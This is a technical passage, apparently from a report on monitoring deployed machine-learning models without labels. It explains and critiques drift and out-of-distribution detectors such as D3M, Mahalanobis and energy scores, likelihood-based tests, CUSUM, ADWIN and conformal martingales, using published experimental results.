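A change in average entropy may be harmless. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed a monitor that should raise an alarm only if the model's error has risen, which they call deterioration. In the terms used here, it is a harmful shift with a tolerance of zero. Their method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring or D3M, has three stages:

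1. **Train.** Fit a classifier whose last layer outputs a Gaussian distribution over the raw class scores instead of fixed scores. The base prediction is the class with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** Take a random sample of m inputs from held-out normal data. For each input, draw 5,000 sets of class scores, convert each set to probabilities and pick a class at random with those probabilities. For each of the 5,000 draws, compute the share of the m inputs on which its class differs from the base prediction, and keep the largest share. Repeat this for 1,000 samples to obtain a reference distribution.
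3. **Deploy.** Compute the same maximum for m recent inputs. Raise an alarm if it reaches the (1 − α) quantile of the reference distribution.

If the data haven't shifted, each test's false-alarm rate is about α. Calibration uses no labels, and after deployment the monitor needs neither labels nor the training data. A hospital can therefore run it without keeping old patient records.

The proofs cover an idealised D3M for binary classification that searches all candidate models of a given type whose error on the old data is at or below a small limit. Their key assumption is that the correct label for each input stays the same, which excludes concept drift. Any rise in the deployed model's error then increases its disagreement with at least one candidate. This is because the candidates include the perfectly correct model, which disagrees with the deployed model exactly where the deployed model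 is wrong.

Two equally good models can start to disagree on new inputs while the deployed one is still right. Nguyen and colleagues try to exclude this case by requiring disagreement to grow by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between old and new inputs, and ε is the permitted error on old data. But total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, including the event that the two models disagree. Disagreement therefore can't grow by more than κ, so no real shift can satisfy the condition. An alarm is evidence that the model has become less trustworthy on the new inputs, but the theory doesn't establish that its accuracy has fallen.

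The guarantee against false alarms is similarly limited. It covers only shifts in which no equally good model disagrees with the deployed model more often than before, and many harmless shifts do not meet this condition. The paper also identifies harmful shifts that the test will miss. If some candidate already disagrees with the deployed model on the old data at least as much as any candidate does on the new data, the chance of detection is at most on the order of the false-alarm rate. A more accurate base model makes this case less likely.

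**What the practical version measures.** D3M replaces the search over models with random draws from the last layer. Nguyen and colleagues found that these draws mostly agreed with the base prediction, so they added the random choice of class, along with a temperature that can flatten the probabilities. The random choice brings ordinary noise into the score. At a temperature of 1, which they used for all datasets but one, a randomly chosen class differs from the base prediction with probability

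1 − (average probability of the predicted class)

If the draws for different inputs are independent, as the paper describes them, the distribution of the test statistic depends only on these top probabilities. With 50 inputs at 90% confidence each, an average draw differs from the base prediction on 5 inputs, and the most divergent of 5,000 draws typically differs on 14. These numbers would be the same whether every draw of the class scores implied a 90/10 split or the draws conflicted and only averaged 90/10. This version of D3M is therefore closer to a test of average confidence than to a test of mutual information.

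The researchers compared D3M with several alternatives at α = 0.10 on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart-disease patients from different hospitals, a newly collected set of everyday photographs (CIFAR-10.1), and tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17). One alternative applies a statistical test to the entropies from a deep ensemble. Another, Detectron, fine-tunes models to disagree on the new data, which requires access to the training data.

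| Shifts detected, with 10 / 20 / 50 inputs | D3M | Ensemble entropy | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease patients | 38 / 25 / 69% | 13 / 32 / 64% | 24 / 57 / 82% |
| Everyday photographs | 40 / 45 / 74% | 33 / 52 / 68% | 37 / 54 / 83% |
| Tissue slides | 89 / 93 / 99% | 14 / 26 / 82% | 97 / 100 / 96% |

D3M detected shifts far better than ensemble entropy on small samples of tissue slides, but about equally well on the photographs. With 200 inputs, it detected at least 99% of shifts on all three datasets. Its detection rate was erratic on small samples, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between training runs for 50 heart patients.

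These rates are probably higher than a user would get. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly to maximize the detection rate on these same shifts, which a user can't do before the shift has happened. They also counted only training runs whose false-alarm rate on normal data stayed below 10%. A user can apply that filter with held-out normal data, but may have to discard some runs.

All three shifts in the table are harmful, so the table can't show whether D3M ignores harmless ones. The evidence for that comes from hospital records of more than 200,000 patients. The team trained a model on admissions up to mid-2017 to predict death within 14 days, then monitored it in half-year periods through 2021. Performance barely fell, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the alternatives. In a separate test, the team trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85. D3M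 and every other method detected the resulting drop in performance. The age test was easy in one respect, since 7.8% of the oldest group died within the period, compared with 0.8% of the youngest.

### Average confidence on Telegram and Reddit

A simpler monitor averages 1 minus the top probability over recent predictions. This average is the error rate the classifier would have if it were calibrated. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) tested the monitor on two streams of social media posts. One classifier predicted which messages from Telegram channels about the war in Ukraine would be forwarded most, and the other predicted which Reddit posts about climate would get the most votes. Both were logistic regressions on short character sequences rather than deep networks. The researchers trained each classifier only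 once, on the first period.

| Telegram, 2026 | Average of 1 − top probability | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| February | 0.232 | 0.240 |
| March | 0.247 | 0.275 |
| April | 0.242 | 0.309 |
| May | 0.242 | 0.346 |

The monitor's score rose at first, then fell slightly from 0.247 in March to 0.242 in May, while the error rate rose from 0.275 to 0.346. An engineer watching only the score would have concluded that the problem had levelled off in March. On Reddit, the score rose from 0.241 in 2019 to 0.268 in 2023, while the error rate rose from 0.153 to 0.345.

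Calibration also changed, as the two columns show. In January, the Telegram classifier was under-confident, with an error rate 8 points lower than its confidence implied. The expected and actual error rates nearly matched by February, and by May the classifier was over-confident by 10 points. Over the whole period, the monitor's expected error rate rose by 3 points, about a seventh of the 21-point rise in the actual rate.

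Shakhovska and colleagues report rank correlations between the monitor's score and the model's error of 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit, and claim that the monitor anticipates errors up to six years ahead. Each correlation rests on five periods. If the order of the periods were random, a correlation of at least 0.60 would occur 17.5% of the time, and one of at least 0.90 about 4% of the time. The results compare each period's score with the error in that same period, so they show that engineers could have seen a change before the labels arrived, but not before the errors occurred.

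For January, the first period, the coverage of the classifier's nominal 90% prediction sets rose from 91% to 95% as the training set grew. It should have stayed near 90% on new messages from the same month, so some test messages may also have been in the training data. This overlap would make January's error rate too low and exaggerate the increase in February, and that increase accounts for much of the apparent agreement between monitor and error.

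Concept drift may explain why the score stalled after March. The team also measured how easily a second classifier could tell each month's messages from January's, on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure peaked at 0.75 in March and fell to 0.57 in May, while errors kept increasing. If the messages were becoming more like January's, the growing errors probably came at least partly from a change in what readers chose to forward. As with the insulation campaign, no score computed from the inputs alone, including mutual information and D3M, would detect such a change.

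### When the members agree and are wrong

Disagreement can also stay low when the inputs have clearly shifted. Pasini and colleagues explain why by splitting the squared error, averaged over the members of an ensemble, into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Variance is the spread of the members' forecasts, and bias is the distance between their average and the true relation. An epistemic score based on disagreement measures only the variance. If all five heat networks extrapolate to about 50 MW at −18 °C and demand is 55 MW, their disagreement is small but they share an error of about 5 MW. Members with the same architecture and training data are likely to share such errors. In the engineering benchmark described earlier, ensemble intervals usually widened where errors grew, but not by enough.

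Training each ensemble member on different data only partly helps. Mougan and Nielsen (2022), in *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, refit a regression model on many random resamples of the training data and use the width of the prediction intervals as a label-free monitor. To test it, they sort a dataset by one feature, train on the middle third and apply the model to the whole range. They report that the monitor followed the model's error better than tests for input changes did, mainly for models other than deep networks.

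In Mougan and Nielsen's method, the variance part changes from one input to the next, but the combined estimate for bias and noise is the same for all inputs. The intervals therefore don't widen to reflect any growth in bias beyond the training range. Mougan and Nielsen do make a useful point in favour of model-based scores. If an irrelevant feature shifts, a test on the inputs would raise an alarm, but a score from a model that ignores the feature would not.

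Ensemble members can also share errors because of a misleading pattern in the training data. Shakhovska and colleagues planted a rare phrase in 80% of the training messages labelled as widely forwarded. When they added the phrase to messages that were not widely forwarded, the classifier labelled 88% of them as widely forwarded, compared with 28% for a classifier trained without the planted phrase. Accuracy on validation messages prepared in the same way as the training messages rose from 73% to 89%. The experiment used a single classifier, but an ensemble trained on the same messages would very likely learn the same shortcut, and its members would agree on the wrong answer.

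A classifier can remain confident even when its input is corrupted. In another of their experiments, a system for Reddit posts combined a text classifier with one that used data about the author and community. When the researchers corrupted the text input, the combined error was 45%. Giving more weight to whichever classifier was more confident left the error at 45%, because the text classifier stayed confident while it was wrong. Giving less weight to an input that had moved away from its normal distribution lowered the error to 31%, but the same rule raised the error on clean data from 22.7% to 25.4%.

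## Out-of-distribution scores

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how much an input differs from the training data, so it can be high even when every member of an ensemble makes the same prediction. Researchers usually test the score on a mix of normal and OOD inputs. They report its AUC, the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

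### Distance in feature space

The last layer of a network computes the prediction from a list of numbers called features, which the earlier layers extract from the input. Write h(x) for the features of input x. To compute the Mahalanobis score, engineers find the mean μ_c of the features for each class c and a covariance matrix Σ that describes their spread within classes:

Mahalanobis score = smallest value over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

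The inverse covariance scales each deviation by its typical size. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score for the first feature and 16 for the second. A regression network such as the heat forecaster has no classes, so engineers can use one mean for all the training data.

The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a single elliptical cluster. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this assumption:

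nearest-neighbour score = distance from h(x) to the k-th closest training example, measured between features

With k = 1, one odd training example can make an out-of-distribution input look normal, so engineers usually choose a larger k. They must also store the features of the training data, or of a sample of it.

Distance-based scores fail if the network hasn't learned features that set foreign inputs apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features that separate cats from trucks also fit dogs, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUC of only 0.54.

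Irrelevant features cause errors too. In tests with four networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Li and colleagues used out-of-distribution images to choose the most informative directions in feature space. This raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for detecting one out-of-distribution dataset made others harder to detect, and engineers don't know in advance which kinds of data they will encounter.

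### The energy score

A classifier computes its probabilities from raw class scores called logits. The energy score combines the logits z_k of all classes:

E(x) = −T ln Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

T is a constant, often 1. Low energy suggests a familiar input. Confidence depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall level. For example, logits of 10 and 0 give the same confidence as logits of 5 and −5, about 99.995%, but with T = 1 the energies are about −10 and −5.

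Like all scores based on logits, energy can flag an ambiguous input as foreign. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network is uncertain. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores separated these normal photographs from foreign ones with an AUC of only about 0.6. Networks also often make confident predictions on foreign images. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted more than 60% of foreign images on average.

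### Why foreign images can have a higher likelihood

Input likelihood requires a separate generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs. One type, the normalizing flow, is an invertible network f that turns an image into noise with a known density p_z:

ln p(x) = ln p_z(f(x)) + ln |det(∂f/∂x)|

The last term, the volume term, accounts for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x.

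Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that such a model can assign a high density to foreign inputs, which should have a low one. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested it on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They repeated the experiment with FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The table gives the results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

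| Training data | Normal test images | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A monitor that flagged only inputs with low likelihood would miss the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five flows didn't help. But a flow trained on house numbers did give CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood.

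Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by variance. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them. Suppose a model describes one pixel value as Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For data with mean 0 and variance s², the average log density is

−½ ln(2π) − s²/2

This is −1.42 nats for normal data with s² = 1, and −1.04 for foreign data with s² = 0.25. Over 3,072 independent pixel values, the foreign data would gain 1,152 nats. For a general model, the corresponding approximation is

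average ln p on foreign data − average ln p on training data ≈ ½ tr[C (Σ_foreign − Σ_training)]

Here Σ is the covariance of the pixel values, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and C is the matrix of second derivatives of ln p at the common mean. If the log density curves downwards there, data with less variance have a higher likelihood. The explanation also predicts that greyer images have a higher likelihood, and they did. The approximation assumes equal means, and the researchers could simplify it fully only for flows with a constant volume term, though a flow of that kind still gave the house numbers a higher likelihood.

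### The typicality test

A region of high density can contain very little probability if its volume is small. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the mean, but almost all its samples lie at a distance of about √3072 ≈ 55 from it. If the mean is a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, yet the model will practically never generate anything like it.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed a test that also treats unusually high likelihood as suspicious. For a batch of M inputs, it computes

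ε̂ = |average of −ln p(x) over the batch − H|

where H is the average of −ln p(x) over the training data. To set the threshold, engineers draw many batches of M inputs from held-out normal data, compute ε̂ for each and take the 99th percentile.

In the heat example, suppose a temperature sensor sticks at the winter average and the model of the inputs is a Gaussian for temperature. Each reading then has the highest possible density. Its negative log-likelihood is 0.5 nats below average, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.71 for normal readings. But the mean negative log-likelihood of 100 independent normal readings has a standard error of 0.07, so a batch of 100 stuck readings is clearly abnormal.

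| Glow trained on | Foreign images | Batches flagged, M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test flagged at most 2% of normal batches in these experiments. It failed when Glow was trained on photographs of celebrities, because CIFAR-10 images then had almost the same distribution of likelihoods as celebrity photographs. Larger batches can't solve this problem, since the test uses only the average likelihood.

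### The likelihood debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists three explanations: typicality, errors in estimating the density, and likelihoods that depend mostly on low-level image features rather than on what the image shows.

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect density model wouldn't solve the problem. To decide whether an input is foreign, one needs the ratio

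p(x | foreign) / p(x | normal)

and a model of normal data supplies only the denominator. In one of their experiments, detection improved steadily as they made a density model of ImageNet features fit its training data less well. Similarly, *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows mostly detect foreign inputs better than fully trained ones.

Recent methods add other information to the likelihood. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) compares each input with a stored set of normal examples and adds more noise to less similar inputs before passing them to the flow. Normal inputs then receive higher likelihoods than out-of-distribution inputs, as intended. But the method also works when the flow receives only noise in place of the image, which suggests that its performance comes mostly from the comparison with stored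 examples.

Other researchers test more than a single likelihood value. *The Signal in the Noise* applies goodness-of-fit tests to a model's internal representation. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) works on batches and uses a probabilistic circuit, a model that builds a density from sums and products of simpler ones. The method keeps the likelihoods from all the circuit's nodes, not just the final value.

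### Single-input flags and window tests

A score can reveal that the share of foreign inputs has risen even if it is too weak to identify them individually. Suppose a detector flags 5% of normal inputs and 80% of foreign ones, and 3% of 1,000 recent inputs are foreign. It would flag about 49 normal inputs and 24 foreign ones, so most flags would be false alarms, but the total of about 73 would be well above the 50 expected if all the inputs were normal.

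| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 970 | 48.5 |
| Foreign | 30 | 24 |
| Total | 1,000 | 72.5 |

Only a third of the flags are correct, so a person checking each one would mostly find normal inputs. But the flag rate has risen from 5% to about 7.3%. If the inputs are independent, the standard error of a 5% rate over 1,000 inputs is 0.69 percentage points, so the rise is more than three standard errors. With 100 inputs, it would be only about one standard error and easy to mistake for chance.

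AUC doesn't depend on the share of foreign inputs, so it doesn't reflect this problem. If half the inputs were foreign, 94% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

A window can also be abnormal even if each input in it is normal. The stuck temperature sensor is one example. Another is a month in which every day looks like some day in the training data, but cold days are three times as common as before.

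### Two-sample tests on a network's outputs

The usual window test reduces each input to a few numbers, then compares their distribution in a recent window with that in a reference window. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) describes *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019), an influential comparison of such tests on small images. The best method in that comparison used the classifier's output probabilities. It applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each class's probabilities in the two windows and reported a shift if the smallest p-value was below α/d, where d is the number of classes. This Bonferroni correction limits the chance of a false alarm across all d tests. With α = 0.05 and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the threshold is 0.00005.

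An alternative, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares all dimensions at once. It checks whether inputs from the same window are more similar to each other than to inputs from the other window.

### A window test based on abstention

Bar-Shalom and colleagues propose a faster method based on selective prediction. It tracks the answer rate, meaning the share of inputs on which the classifier is confident enough to answer. The method has four steps:

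1. Compute the classifier's confidence on a large set of normal inputs, using one minus the predictive entropy. No labels are necessary.
2. For each of ten target answer rates, find a confidence threshold and a lower bound b_j on the long-run answer rate at that threshold. Each bound holds with 99% confidence.
3. In a recent window, compute the actual answer rate r_j at each threshold.
4. Average the shortfalls and use a t-test to check whether the result is above zero:

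V = (1/10) Σ_j max(0, b_j − r_j)

After step 2, the monitor stores only the ten thresholds and bounds. In a simulated run with a million normal inputs, it took about 0.0005 seconds per window, compared with 95 seconds for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on output probabilities.

The researchers tested it on ImageNet with noise, rotation, zoom, adversarial changes and new kinds of images. The table shows the average AUC for distinguishing shifted windows from normal ones with ResNet50, one of the three networks they used.

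| Test | 10 inputs | 50 inputs | 200 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-rate bounds | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, output probabilities | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| MMD, features | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| t-test on predictive entropy | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The bounds helped most with small windows. But users shouldn't treat the t-test's significance level as a false-alarm rate. Each bound limits the long-run answer rate, and in a window of ten normal inputs the actual rate will often be lower by chance. The t-test also treats the ten results for each input as independent, although they all come from the same confidence value. (The AUC figures don't depend on the chosen significance level.)

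The method also detects only drops in confidence. If a shift makes the network more confident, the answer rates rise and V stays at zero, whereas a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could detect the change.

### A chi-squared test on activations

Ayers, Ramanan and Khan (2025), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing*, monitor the activations of a network's hidden nodes, the values these nodes output for each input. They trained three small networks on handwritten digits, then inverted the test images or added noise. For each node, they compared random groups of 500 activations from normal validation data and from the new data. They sorted each pair of groups into 30 bins and computed

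χ² = Σ (new count − normal count)² / normal count

A comparison passes if χ² is at most 49.6, the 99% critical value for 29 degrees of freedom. A node passes if more than half of its 20 comparisons pass. The final score is the share of nodes that pass.

| Network | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, inverted | Nodes passing, normal | Nodes passing, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 91% | 5% | 60% | 0.2% |
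| Convolutional | 93% | 11% | 74% | 0.5% |
| Vision transformer | 89% | 10% | 77% | 0.4% |

As the researchers increased the noise, accuracy and the share of passing nodes both fell. Ayers and colleagues call these changes concept drift, but a digit keeps its meaning when its image is inverted, so this report classes them as covariate shifts. The experiment included no shift that clearly left accuracy intact, so it can't show whether the test also reacts to harmless changes.

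The low pass rates on normal data cast doubt on the threshold. If each comparison had a 1% chance of failing, almost every node would pass, but 23% to 40% failed. One likely reason is that the formula treats the normal counts as exact, although they come from a random group of only 500. When both groups vary by chance, χ² is about twice as large as the standard table assumes. With 30 well-filled bins, it would average about 58, which is above the critical value. Engineers using this test should set the alarm threshold from the pass rates they observe on normal data.

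### TRUST-LAPSE

*TRUST-LAPSE* (Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer, 2022) combines a score for each input with a test over a window of inputs. The score is the product of a Mahalanobis distance, which uses a separate covariance matrix for each class, and a measure based on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature vectors. Both use a random sample of the training data, and a sample of 2% worked almost as well as the full training set.

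The monitor then compares the latest scores with an equal number of reference scores (25 for images, 50 for speech and brain recordings). It uses the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether scores in one set tend to be higher than those in the other.

The team trained the seizure-detection network on brain recordings of patients aged 20 to 60 at one hospital. The foreign recordings came from children and from another institution. The single-input score had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.65 for the best alternative. To test the complete monitor, the team simulated 1,000 streams of 10,000 recordings that switched between normal and foreign data. The monitor's trust-or-flag decisions were wrong for less than 10% of recordings in 73% of streams, and less than 20% in 93%.

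These error rates make the monitor look better than it would be in use. Bhaskhar and colleagues didn't count errors made before a change was detected, provided the detection came within one window. In some streams, only about 20% of the data were expected to be foreign, so a monitor that never raised a flag would also be wrong about 20% of the time. They also split the test results into "trust" and "flag" with a clustering algorithm that always forms two groups, so the monitor would flag some inputs even on a stream without any shift.

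### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A network may make accurate predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Bhaskhar and colleagues trained a network to recognise spoken digits and found that it also worked well on digits from a different collection of recordings. A useful monitor should accept those recordings and flag other spoken words, which the network can't classify correctly. The table compares the AUC for this task with the AUC for flagging everything outside the original collection, including the new digit recordings.

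| Score | Flagging only other words | Flagging other words and new digit recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| TRUST-LAPSE | 0.74 | 0.51 |

The entropy and dropout scores responded strongly to the change of recordings, although the change did little harm. They would have looked like the best scores on an ordinary OOD benchmark, which tests only whether an input comes from the training collection.

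The same change can harm another model's accuracy. A weaker network trained on the second collection had an accuracy of 97% on familiar recordings but 42% on digits from the first collection. TRUST-LAPSE correctly flagged those digits.

Large windows also make harmless shifts easy to detect. In the ImageNet tests by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, a slight zoom reduced ResNet50's accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. With a window of 1,000 inputs, both the answer-rate bounds and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on output probabilities detected it with an AUC of 1.00. An engineer who tolerates a ten-point drop would consider this a false alarm, so a detected shift still needs a separate test of whether accuracy has fallen.

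A network may also predict badly on a familiar input, either because of concept drift, as after the insulation campaign, or because the outcome is too noisy for any model to predict well. OOD scores stay normal in both cases.

Training a network to better detect out-of-distribution images can increase its classification errors. Outlier exposure, a common method, trains a classifier to give uncertain predictions on images from outside its training classes. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the classes the network was trained on.

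## Turning a stream of scores into an alarm

An alarm threshold has to account for how often engineers run the test. Suppose the heat company tests its latest forecast errors every morning, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Over a year, a false alarm is almost certain. Tests on overlapping windows are correlated, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly than it would with independent tests.

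Engineers who know they will run exactly 30 tests can divide the 5% by 30 and run each test at 0.17%. Detecting a fall in coverage from 90% to 73% then takes about 54 labels instead of 25, by the sample-size formula used earlier. The correction also requires an end date, which most deployed models don't have.

Methods for open-ended streams limit false alarms either by capping the probability of ever raising one or by guaranteeing a minimum average run length, the mean time until the first false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that no method can have both a cap below 100% and a finite average run length. If the chance of ever raising a false alarm is 5%, the other 95% of normal streams never have one, so the average run length is infinite. A method with a finite average run length will therefore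 eventually raise a false alarm, even if the data never shift.

A long average run length doesn't rule out early false alarms. If they occur at a constant rate with a mean of 1,000 hours, about 15% of normal streams have one in the first week.

### CUSUM, Page–Hinkley, DDM and ADWIN

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up deviations that would be unremarkable one at a time. Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017), in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, trace it to a rule that Page published in 1954 for detecting a rise in a Gaussian mean. Engineers choose a reference value k between the normal mean and the mean they want to detect. After each score they update

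G = max(0, previous G + score − k)

and raise an alarm when G reaches a threshold h.

Suppose the score is the heat forecast minus the outcome, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 MW in normal operation. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a normal hour lowers G by 0.5 on average, so G stays near zero. If the forecasts become 1 MW too high, G rises by 0.5 an hour on average and reaches the threshold after about 10 hours. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, false alarms come about 940 hours (39 days) apart.

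If engineers know the distributions of the scores before and after the change, they can add up log-likelihood ratios instead. CUSUM then has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average run length. Volkhonskiy and colleagues object that engineers rarely know both distributions in practice.

The Page–Hinkley test replaces the known normal mean with a running average of the scores. It adds up each score's deviation from that average, minus a small allowance δ, and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds its lowest value so far by more than λ. A slow shift also moves the running average, which makes the shift harder to detect. Both δ and λ are in the units of the score, so values that suit errors in megawatts may be useless for errors in kilowatts.

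The Drift Detection Method (DDM) works on a stream of right and wrong predictions. It tracks the error rate p since the last reset and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/t), where t is the number of predictions since that reset. It also stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when p + s was lowest. DDM usually issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and reports drift when it reaches p_min + 3s_min.

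Because p includes every prediction since the reset, DDM detects a change more slowly the longer it has been running. Suppose a classifier has had an error rate of 10% for 1,000 predictions, and the rate then doubles. Ignoring chance variation, DDM reports drift after about 240 more predictions. If the change comes after 10,000 predictions, it takes about 640.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, doesn't need a fixed window length. It keeps a window of recent scores, stored compactly as summaries of blocks, and compares the averages of the older and newer parts at many possible split points. If the two averages differ too much, it drops the older part and reports a change. For scores between 0 and 1, the original rule allows a difference of

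ε = √[(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) / 2]

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total, and δ is the permitted false-alarm probability. With 900 older scores, 100 newer ones and δ = 0.002, the averages must differ by 0.28. A smaller change needs more new data.

| Detector | What it stores | What it compares | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | One running sum | The sum with a threshold | An average run length, if the normal distribution is known |
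| Page–Hinkley | A running average, a sum and its minimum | The sum with its minimum | Nothing without further assumptions |
| DDM | Error rate and its best past value | Current rate with the best past rate | Nothing over a whole stream |
| ADWIN | A window of variable length | Older and newer averages | A limit on false alarms for each check |

Farran points out that ADWIN limits the chance of a false alarm only at each check, so the total chance can still grow as checks accumulate.

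### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm without knowing the distribution of the scores. Engineers build it in four steps:

1. **Compute p-values.** Compute each new score's conformal p-value from all scores so far. Under exchangeability, these p-values are independent and uniform.
2. **Choose a betting function.** Before each p-value arrives, choose a function f that is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1.
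3. **Accumulate capital.** Start with a capital of 1 and multiply it by f(p) after each p-value.
4. **Raise an alarm.** Stop when the capital reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm.

For example, the function f(p) = 1.5 − p is a bet on small p-values. It multiplies the capital by 1.4 if p = 0.1 and by 0.6 if p = 0.9. If the p-values are uniform, the expected factor is 1, so the bet is fair. The capital is then a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value.

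The threshold follows from Ville's inequality:

P(capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose a gambler starts a fair game with a capital of 1 and stops if it reaches 100. If the capital reaches 100 with probability q, the expected final capital is at least 100q. A fair game can't raise the expected capital above 1, so q is at most 1%. This bound holds for the whole stream, however often engineers check the capital.

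The delay depends on how fast the logarithm of the capital grows after a change. With a threshold of 100 and average growth of 0.05 per observation, an alarm takes about

ln(100) / 0.05 ≈ 92 observations

Reducing the permitted false-alarm probability from 1% to 0.01% only doubles this, to about 184.

The betting function determines how fast the capital grows. The function 1.5 − p multiplies it by at most 1.5 per observation, so the capital needs at least 12 observations to reach 100, however large the shift. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the power martingale, which uses f(p) = εp^(ε−1). With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and any p-value above 0.25 reduces it. This function responds faster to extreme scores, but it works badly if the shift produces large p-values.

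Vovk and colleagues' Simple Jumper strategy deals with the unknown direction by dividing the capital equally among three accounts. One bets on small p-values, one bets on large ones, and one doesn't bet. Before every bet, the strategy redistributes 1% of the total equally among the accounts, so none runs out of capital.

### Results on wine data

Vovk and colleagues used the switch from white to red wines described earlier to compare the plain capital with two variants. The CUSUM variant uses the largest ratio of current capital to any past capital, so it measures growth since the lowest point. The Shiryaev–Roberts variant adds up the ratios for all past times. For both variants, a threshold of c guarantees an average run length of at least c observations.

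| Score | Capital reaches 100 | CUSUM reaches 10⁴ | Shiryaev–Roberts reaches 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training wine | 29 | 29 | 27 |
| Signed residual, neural network | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| PIT, random forest | 199 | 196 | 177 |
| Absolute residual, support vector regression | 720 | 721 | 562 |

Each number is the median position of the alarm among the red wines. The distance to the nearest training wine gave the fastest alarm without using any labels, but it would do so even if the model predicted red wines well. With absolute residuals from support vector regression, at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm in 1,000 red wines.

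In a related experiment, the neural network's signed residuals made the martingales grow faster than any other model's signed residuals did, and the neural network also lost the most accuracy on red wine. The team ran three martingales on different splits of the training data. If engineers retrain when any of the three reaches 100, the probability that a false alarm ever triggers retraining is at most 3%.

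The plain capital and the CUSUM variant had nearly the same delays, although their thresholds differ by a factor of 100. This is probably because the stream began with 1,000 white wines. In simulations with uniform p-values, the Simple Jumper's capital typically shrinks by a factor of about 50 over 1,000 observations. To reach 100 after that, it must grow about 5,000-fold, which is close to the 10,000-fold growth that CUSUM requires.

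### Changes after a long quiet period

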